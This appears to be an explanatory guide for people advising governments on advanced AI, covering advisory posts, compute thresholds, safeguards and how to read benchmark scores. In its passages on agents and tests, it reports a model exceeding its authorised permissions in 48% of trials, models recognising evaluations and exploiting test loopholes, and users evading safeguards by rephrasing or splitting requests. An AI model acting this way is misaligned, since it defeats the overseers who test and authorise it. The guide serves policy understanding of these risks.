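# Government and policy careers advising on advanced AI

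## Who advises governments on AI, and in what posts

A policy adviser informs and recommends, while someone else has the authority to decide. Governments working out what to do about artificial intelligence rely on a fairly small number of advisers in leaders' offices, departments, testing bodies, legislatures and outside research organisations. Some begin with almost no instructions. In *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional aides who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing else.

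Legislative aides who cover AI have to work out which proposals their member should back, what is wrong with each, and whom to believe about it, usually alongside several unrelated subjects. The proposals vary widely. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on how to govern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Another bill, the GUARD Act, would require chatbots to check users' ages. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026.

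Politicians have no time to become expert in everything they vote on, so they rely heavily on people they trust, according to *AI policy in the US government*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. That trust depends partly on what a person knows and partly on whether others like and rely on them. A politician who cannot check a claim about what a model can do can still form a view of the person making it, so a decision may rest on an adviser's technical judgment that nobody else involved was able to test.

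AI has made such judgments more frequent and more urgent. By late 2026 the strongest models worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had solved famous open problems in mathematics and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, but methods for controlling and monitoring them remained imperfect. Officials outside technology ministries now need advice on AI too. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* cites people who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could do great damage to American banks.

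### Advising, deciding and lobbying

Britain separates advisers from decision-makers fairly clearly. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, made Kanishka Narayan the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan is an elected politician, and Cabinet is where the government settles its policy. Jade Leung was the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI until the end of that September. She "helped shape the government's approach", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but ministers made the decisions.

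Lobbyists also inform and advise officials, and often know more than the officials do, but their recommendations serve whoever pays them. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6m on lobbying in the year before Transformer's article, compared with $16.5m for Google and $26m for Meta, though those sums cover every issue the companies care about. Companies also brief congressional staff. Hammond's example of this conflict of interest is Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but earns its revenue from the sales that export rules would restrict. An aide can learn a lot from such a company but still needs someone else to point out what it left out.

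### Formal and informal power

Advisers' posts differ most in the kind of power they carry. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide that 80,000 Hours first published in November 2025, defines formal power as legal authority to spend money, write binding rules, or investigate and sue. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has formal power over companies that make deceptive claims about AI products. Informal power consists of setting the agenda, getting access to the decision-maker, coordinating other offices, and arguing well. White House offices cannot create laws, but they can steer the agencies that carry out laws and can broker compromises among those agencies.

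Tom Kalil worked on technology policy in the White House for 16 years under Presidents Clinton and Obama, largely by informal means. He explained some of them to Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*. If he wanted a line in a presidential speech, he found the speechwriter and asked for it. If he needed a cabinet member's support, he drafted the email and asked his boss to send it. He also set dates for meetings with the president, because the deadline forced other people to finish what they had promised.

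Informal influence can also override a formal process. By May 2026, a White House team had spent months preparing an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. The order would have put AI models through an extended government review. That month David Sacks, a venture capitalist, persuaded President Trump to drop it, though Sacks had no legal authority to stop it himself. He had left his post as the president's lead AI adviser two months earlier for a seat on an advisory council. According to Mint's unnamed sources, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call, and both she and Bessent were taken by surprise. The sources were inside the dispute, so the details deserve some caution.

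Timing changes what either kind of power can achieve. A policy window is a short period when an issue has enough attention to make large decisions possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which vastly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kalil gave Wiblin and Harris a smaller and more instructive example. Before the Ebola crisis, he had heard a briefing on a project at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aimed to protect people against a new disease much faster than a conventional vaccine could. Researchers would identify the antibodies of someone who had survived an infection, then make synthetic genetic material that encodes them. Nobody had budgeted for Ebola when it broke out, so the administration had to ask Congress for emergency money. Kalil got funding for the DARPA approach added to the request. He thought it might help against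 Ebola, but his main aim was to prepare for later diseases, perhaps including engineered ones. He could use the window because he already had a specific proposal and knew which document to put it in.

### The kinds of post

The table below describes the usual arrangement, mostly in the United States. Individual posts vary, and a few people hold two at once.

| Post | Who chooses the holder | How long it tends to last | Main power |
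| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser to a head of government | The president or prime minister, or their close aides | Months to a few years | Informal: access, agenda, argument |
| Political appointee | The president; the Senate confirms the most senior | At most until the administration ends, often less | Formal at the head of an agency; largely informal in the White House |
| Career civil servant | The department, through merit-based hiring | Years or decades, under governments of any party | Formal, within delegated limits: rules, grants, enforcement |
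| Technical tester | The testing body | Varies with the contract | Informal: findings that other officials may act on |
| Personal staff in Congress | One member | While the member holds the seat and wants them | Informal: advice on bills and votes |
| Committee staff in Congress | The committee's leaders in each party | Often until the leadership or majority changes | Informal, but close to formal: they draft and revise bills |
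| State official | A governor, legislator or state agency | From one legislative session to a whole career | Formal in agencies, informal in legislative offices |
| Think-tank or contract researcher | The research organisation | Years, often between government jobs | Informal: analysis, argument, contacts |

**Advisers to heads of government** have the best access and some of the shortest tenures. In December 2024 Trump announced that David Sacks would be his "AI and crypto czar", "czar" being an informal title for a president's lead adviser on a subject. Sacks served as a special government employee, a status that allows at most 130 days of work in any 12 months, and in March 2026 he said that he had reached the end of his time, as The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reported. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had shaped the administration's AI action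 plan, was due to leave at the end of June to start an outside policy institution (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In October Trump made Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, the new czar and put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. The appointment's effect on the industry was unclear because federal regulation of AI was limited, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton does, however, have formal authority through his intelligence post, which the czar's title alone would not give him.

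Britain has a larger structure around its prime minister. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Lord Vallance. Ollie Ilott runs it as a director general, one of the most senior grades in the permanent civil service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment in August. When Leung stepped back from full-time work, the government kept her as the taskforce's security adviser and said it would appoint a new Adviser on AI.

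**Political appointees** are officials whom the government of the day chooses and who usually leave when it does. The US executive branch has roughly 4,000 such positions. About 225 are in the Executive Office of the President, a group of more than 20 offices usually called the White House. It has a staff of about 2,000, so most are career officials. Appointees have the most formal power in the departments. For instance, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad, and to whom. 80,000 Hours rates appointed posts as more influential than civil service ones because appointees set strategy, but says the posts almost always require ties to the president's party.

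**Career civil servants** serve governments of any party, and much of a law's effect depends on how they interpret and enforce it. They are supposed to be hired on merit alone, but *The US AI policy landscape* notes that some analysts see elements of political vetting in the Trump administration's recent changes. Their rank is a poor guide to their influence. Jason Matheny (2017), then director of IARPA, the research-funding agency of the US intelligence services, said that fairly junior people in the White House budget office influenced multi-billion-dollar decisions. He also described programme managers at IARPA and similar agencies, who fall somewhere between permanent officials and short-term experts. They are scientists, typically in their thirties, who serve for a limited term of usually no more than five years and each have formal authority over tens of millions of dollars. One of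 them, the biologist John Julias, had more than $50m to develop ways of checking whether DNA sequences ordered from a synthesis machine are dangerous.

**Technical testers** run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the United States they work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISSI by November 2026. Its staff measure the capabilities of American and foreign models and look for ways people could misuse a model or lose control of it. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government has exempted from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for specialists. Test results do not bind companies by themselves and matter when a minister, regulator or developer acts on them, so testers depend on steady leadership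 and a reputation for accuracy. CAISI has lacked steady leadership. Chris Fall resigned as its head in July 2026 after three months, with no public explanation (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

**Congressional staff** are mainly either personal staff or committee staff. Personal staff work for one senator or representative and handle many subjects, along with requests from constituents. Committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and draft much of its legislation. Bills normally go through a committee, which can rewrite or kill them, so committee staff tend to have more say over the text. *The US AI policy landscape* offers a rule of thumb that Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than personal offices, and the majority party more than the minority, but warns that the culture of a particular office can outweigh all of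 this. Aides cannot vote, but their wording can end up in binding national laws or the federal budget of about $6 trillion a year, which only Congress can approve.

**State officials** can often act sooner. Many state legislatures have one dominant party and small staffs with little technical expertise, so one capable adviser can have a lot of influence. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. New York followed with its own transparency law, the RAISE Act. Large companies sometimes apply a big state's rules nationwide, so a state official's work can have effects well beyond the state. But Congress can override state law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and that December the president issued an executive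 order intended to weaken such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

**Think-tank and contract researchers** are the furthest from the decision. Think tanks publish analysis, brief officials in private, and supply people to new administrations that share their outlook. Contractors such as RAND do research that agencies commission. Contractors can also work inside an agency. Most of the people working at IARPA in 2017 were contractors, Matheny said, because the agency needed more kinds of expertise than it could hire. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, judged that most think tanks would fail most of the time if they were measured by whether governments adopt their policies. A researcher may wait years for someone with power to read a proposal, then see it move quickly once a policy window opens.

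### The first calls to take these posts

People worried about severe risks from advanced AI began explicitly urging one another to work in government in 2017. On 3 June, Matheny told a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, that they were nowhere near filling the useful government jobs. At about the same time, Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. It distinguished researchers from "practitioners", who would put policies into effect from inside governments and companies, and advised practitioners to work towards the most influential relevant position they could get. In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Brundage said that governments needed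 in-house experts who could deal with any AI crisis. He was less sure that governments should take the lead, since that might feed an arms race.

His colleague Carrick Flynn also worried about moving too early. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), he argued that nobody yet knew which policies to push for and that a bad law is hard to reverse. He therefore told most readers to build their skills, seek influential positions, especially in the US federal government, and wait for clearer direction. He later marked the essay as no longer endorsed. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) made the idea a standing recommendation. The organization saw room for hundreds of people to build the necessary expertise, but conceded that someone could spend a whole career this way and achieve little.

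## The technical knowledge an adviser needs

An adviser needs to know enough about how companies build and test models to see where a proposed rule would work and where it wouldn't, and to notice when a claim about a model rests on a weak test. They don't need to have trained a model themselves.

### How companies build a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies set the weights in stages, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes for policymakers, drawing on more than 100 experts. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and software adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

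Developers then adapt the resulting "base model" in post-training. They may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to other software to make a system that people can use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat window.

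A legislator who thinks of training as one event with a clear end is likely to attach a rule to the wrong moment. Suppose a bill requires a safety test "when training is complete". The developer might test the base model, which few customers will ever use, or the first released version, which lacks everything the company adds over the following months. Those additions matter. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A better bill would require a new test after any substantial change, though its drafters would have to define "substantial".

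### Chips and computing power

Computing power appeals to policymakers as something to regulate because chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at the border. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for access to chips. Some researchers want governments to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that these checks are easier for training than for later use. A long training run usually has one large, identifiable customer, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs.

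Limits on training also depend on assumptions that may not last. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, such limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the limit stay harmless. Distributed training, which spreads one job across several sites, could let a developer build a dangerous model on clusters each small enough to be legal. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

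Companies need chips to run AI models as well as to train them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that companies use about four times as much computation to run models as to train them, and predicts that the share used to run them will grow. An official who considers only how chip export controls slow training will overlook how they affect the number of copies of a model a country can run and how long each copy can work on a problem.

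### Calculating training computation

Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. Anyone can estimate where a model falls if its developer publishes two numbers: how many parameters it has, and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it processed in training. The rule of thumb is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

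The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the estimate should include only the parameters in use.

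Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ in the 2023 US executive order. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

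These thresholds count the total operations used in training, not operations per second. "FLOPs" can stand for either, so the two are easily confused. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrongly defines the unit as operations per second. A company with 16,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 69 days to do Llama's training. With ten times as many chips it would need about a week, and the model would be in the same legal category. Export controls limit how fast a company can compute, so they can delay a model without changing whether it crosses a threshold.

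The table shows the main thresholds as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status | Is Llama 3.1 405B above the line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, basic tier | 10²³ | Technical documentation, copyright policy | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | 10²⁵, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force | Yes |
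| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, and developer revenue of at least $500m | Published safety framework, incident reports | Mostly in effect since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked | No |

Even specialists get the status of these laws wrong. CSIS gives January 2027 as the start date for California's law, but most of it took effect a year earlier, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *2026 Year in Preview* (2026). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also treats California's reporting duty as current and New York's as starting in 2027, so CSIS probably confused the two states' laws. In Europe, the delay to the AI Act that made headlines in July 2026 covered many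 "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, but not the duties on the largest models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A law covers many more models if its training computation threshold is 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates, and the true numbers could well be higher because companies do not always disclose how much computation they use.

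### What training computation leaves out

The Llama calculation covers only pre-training. The EU threshold applies to cumulative training computation, so a developer should also count the computation it uses in later training, though this may be small compared with the gain in ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that training a model to reason at length can be extremely efficient and still improve performance significantly. A company can also start from somebody else's model and do only the last stage of training itself.

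The training figure leaves out computation at the time of use. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation and often gives better results. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A system that responded at once answered "a sugar cube", while one that worked through the clues answered "a coffee bean". A developer can let the same model reason for a hundred times as long without changing its training figure. Ansari suggests that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does enough computation at the time of use. He offers these numbers as an illustration and did not measure them. None of the thresholds he surveyed attaches any duty to computation at the time of use.

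Distillation opens another gap. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from its reasoning model R1, not counting V3's pre-training. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself produce the most capable model in the world, but it can quickly spread abilities to companies that no threshold covers. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5m in computation, but legislators dropped the clause. CSIS thinks it would have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques.

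These gaps have led some people to reject thresholds. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen to pick out models for closer examination. That seems right, because a developer can calculate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU can also correct mistakes, because its AI Office can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to ask the legislature for new authority each time, which would have been slower.

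### Agents

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a computer and a memory. Software called scaffolding connects the model to its tools. Rules written for chatbots focus on the text they produce, so they will miss much of the risk from agents, which can send a message or change a file before anyone has reviewed their plans.

Agents also make it harder to decide who is responsible. One company may train a model, another may build the scaffolding, and a third may give the agent access to its customers' accounts. A safety test of the model alone will not show what it can do with tools that someone adds later. A law that puts every duty on the original developer leaves out the company that chose what the agent could access, while a law that puts every duty on the final user may require changes that only the developer can make.

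Developers have begun to test whether agents stay within their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and was reporting on its own product, so an adviser should ask how many trials the result is based on before relying on it.

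### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. This greatly benefits researchers and companies with little money. But a developer cannot take the weights back, users can run the models where nobody is monitoring them, and safeguards are easier to remove.

Officials who forget that published weights cannot be recalled will plan to use powers they do not have. A company can suspend a customer or patch a fault while the weights stay on its own servers. Once it has published them, an order to withdraw the model affects only future downloads from sites that obey. The bill Newsom vetoed included a duty to shut down dangerous models and their derivatives, but no developer can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. A government that wants a say in an open-weight release therefore has to act beforehand, when it knows least about how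 people will use the model.

### Safeguards

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious customers. Bengio and colleagues report that these safeguards have become harder to get around, but that users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. They recommend several layers of safeguards, so that one failure does not leave the model unprotected.

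In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An adviser should make clear that the companies had shown neither that their models would give such help nor that the safeguards would stop every attempt to get it.

How well a safeguard works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models and found that, in his judgement, fifteen already had some commercial technical basis. He judged none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Even so, a minister who hears that a model "has safeguards" needs to know whether they would stop only a curious customer or also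 a foreign intelligence service.

### Reading test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI runs, contains research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run code, using up to a million tokens per problem, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The score therefore measures how often a model solves hard problems that somebody else has already solved, but not whether it can write a convincing proof or choose a question worth asking.

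The best score on this benchmark was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Only 41 of the current problems are private and count towards the score, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points and 97.6% means 40 correct answers.

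The earlier scores predate June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 original problems and removed seven. The revision probably exaggerates the rise, but not by enough to explain it. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 correct answers out of 48. Even if it had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, it would have solved 18 of the other 29, or 62%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them or show further progress. The usual remedy is a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave models $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. An official who quoted either this score or the same model's 97.6% as a measure of its mathematical ability would mislead people.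 AI systems had already resolved several open problems elsewhere, so the low score does not mean that they cannot solve such problems.

#### Contamination and faulty questions

Contamination happens when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of coding ability, asked models to fix 500 real bugs in public software projects. OpenAI, which created the test, stopped using it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problems from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

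Many questions were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious defects in 59.4%. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. The defective problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the instructions would have struggled to score much above 84%. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. An adviser who took that as a sign that AI coding progress was slowing would have misread the result, because the benchmark was no longer a good measure of progress.

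OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some faults make models look worse than they are, while others let incomplete work pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use because it competes on them, but it published examples of the faults that other programmers can check.

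Testers can check for contamination by withholding some questions from the developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had withheld, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them against 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so the results give no clear evidence of contamination but don't rule out a small effect.

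#### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

A test can also understate what a model can do because of weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out its full ability, for example by giving it too little time or poor tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* explains that the adapted software preserved the model's reasoning state. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies under the same conditions, but the higher one is a better guide to danger because a determined attacker will also build good tools.

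Some models can detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A law might allow a company to release any model that behaves well in a government evaluation. If a model behaves well because it detects the evaluation, officials learn little about how it will behave in a bank or a power company. High scores on ability tests are harder to fake this way than good behaviour, but low scores may be unreliable.

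### Questions to ask about a claim

An adviser who hears that a model can do something, or that it is safe, can ask:

- Which version did the testers use, with what software around it, and is that what people will actually use?
- What earned a mark, and how many problems does a difference of a few points represent?
- Could the model have seen the questions or answers, and how did anyone check?
- How much time, money and skill did the testers put into getting the best performance out of it?
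- Could the model tell that it was in a test?
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and can anyone else repeat it?
- Against whom do the safeguards work, and would they survive if someone obtained the weights?
- If harm is rising or falling, how much has use of the technology changed over the same period?

Advisers often cannot rely on the law to require independent testing. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, but not to hire one. CSIS reports that New York's legislators removed a requirement to hire one from the RAISE Act, while Illinois included one in SB 315, a bill it had approved by June 2026.

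Mengesha and colleagues give an example of why the amount of use matters when interpreting incident counts. They estimate that reported incidents involving self-driving vehicles on American roads fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of reported incidents rose from 537 to 1,021, but the distance driven more than tripled. The incident counts come from a federal regulator, but the 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

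### Keeping the knowledge current

An accurate briefing on AI can become misleading within months. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics problems that require novel insight. By the end of summer 2026, AI systems had resolved several open problems, and in August a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

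Some technical knowledge lasts longer than the rest. The basic account of pre-training has changed little in years, and a compute threshold stays the same until a legislature or regulator amends it. But a claim about which model is best, or what no model can do, may go out of date in the week between a draft and a meeting. Advisers can date every such claim and check it again just before the minister or member uses it.

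Professionals who follow AI risk do not have a very systematic way of keeping up. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 specialists in government, companies, universities and civil society, 31 by video interview and the rest in writing. The specialists said they relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and that it was hard to tell from these whether a particular kind of incident was becoming more common. In a survey of 44 people, many of whom had also been consulted, all 11 from policy and civil society gave their need to stay up to date the highest possible rating.

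The survey and interviews agree less on how hard this is. Six of those 11 said that knowing which risks were increasing was towards the easy end of the scale. Only five of the 42 people consulted worked in government, and the researchers were asking about demand for a method they had designed. The study helps show how such people get their information, but it is weak evidence of how well informed government advisers are.

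News alerts tend to bring dramatic, English-language stories, and contacts at AI companies know most about their own products. An adviser can partly make up for these gaps by consulting benchmark pages that record corrections, reading the text of a law instead of a summary, and asking a researcher with no stake in the result to explain a surprising score. Such explanations may become more important if, as Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026, new benchmarks have to give up at least one convenient feature of the old ones: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or human experts who still outperform the models.

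## Knowledge of how government works, and how people get these jobs

An adviser who understands a model well can still take a good proposal to someone with no power to adopt it. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 to TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, hoping to work on consumer protection. She ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, she recalls that when she arrived, she knew only what she had seen in the news, which often featured the people who were loudest on social media. Those people usually had little say over decisions. A member's leadership position, committee and years of service mattered more than having good ideas.

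### Who has authority over what

Congress divides subjects among its committees, and the executive branch divides them among departments, so an adviser with a proposal first has to find the committee and department that handle its subject. The table covers the main AI subjects.

| Subject | Executive body | Main committees in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing and technical standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI | House Science; Senate Commerce |
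| Chip exports | Bureau of Industry and Security | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking |
| Deceptive or unsafe consumer products | Federal Trade Commission | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce |
| Military AI | Department of War | Both Armed Services committees |
| National laboratories and their supercomputers | Department of Energy | House Science; Senate Energy |
| Money for any of these | Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's request | Both Appropriations committees |

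Some of these pairings are hard to guess. Few newcomers would take a chip proposal to the Senate Banking Committee, one of the two committees that handle export controls, and 80,000 Hours leaves both off its list of those worth targeting. It does warn that a House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name focuses its AI work mostly on copyright and patents.

### How an agency makes a rule

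A federal agency can impose duties on companies only if Congress has given it the power by law. To collect the reports required by President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. The department took more than ten months to publish a proposed rule, then gave the public 30 days to comment. To make the rule binding, it still had to consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final version with its reasons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never became binding. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency usually has to go through the same steps to repeal one.

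The White House also reviews significant rules, through an office within the Office of Management and Budget. The office reviews each rule before the agency proposes it and again before it becomes final, and each review can take up to three months.

Companies can then sue. A court can strike down a rule if the agency went beyond its legal authority, skipped a required step or failed to give a reasoned explanation. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. This makes it riskier to base AI rules on old laws that never mention AI. An aide who wants an agency to have the power to demand evaluation results should write that power explicitly into the bill.

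Congress has exempted export controls from the usual comment period and from most of the usual grounds for a lawsuit, so the Commerce Department can change the rules on chips with almost no notice. Advice on chips, including mistaken advice, can therefore take effect much faster than advice on testing.

### Budgets and clearance

Congress usually passes two laws to start a programme, one to authorise it and another, normally annual, to fund it. If a law requires CAISI to test every frontier model but Congress doesn't appropriate the money, CAISI's director has to take staff off other work or test badly. Agencies start preparing their budget requests about 18 months before the financial year begins, so an agency that wants money for October 2028 would start in about April 2027. When Congress misses its funding deadline, it usually extends the previous year's funding temporarily and forbids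 new programmes in the meantime. 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate the appropriations committees, which control the budgets of every agency that works on AI.

Agencies also have to clear one another's drafts, meaning each office with an interest reads the text and can object. The Office of Management and Budget circulates draft executive orders and the administration's proposed bills, and the Justice Department checks that an order is legal. An order on model testing might go to Commerce, which would run the tests, to Energy, which has the nuclear expertise, and to the intelligence agencies, which would want to protect their sources. Experienced drafters call the office most likely to object before circulating a draft. When two departments disagree, the easiest fix is often to make the wording vaguer, so the drafter has to know which words the policy depends on and refuse to give those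 up.

### The one-page memo

An adviser may get five minutes of a decision-maker's time. A page of about 450 words takes two of them to read and leaves three for questions. Suppose a senator has to vote on whether developers must hire outside testers. An aide might write something like this (the case is invented):

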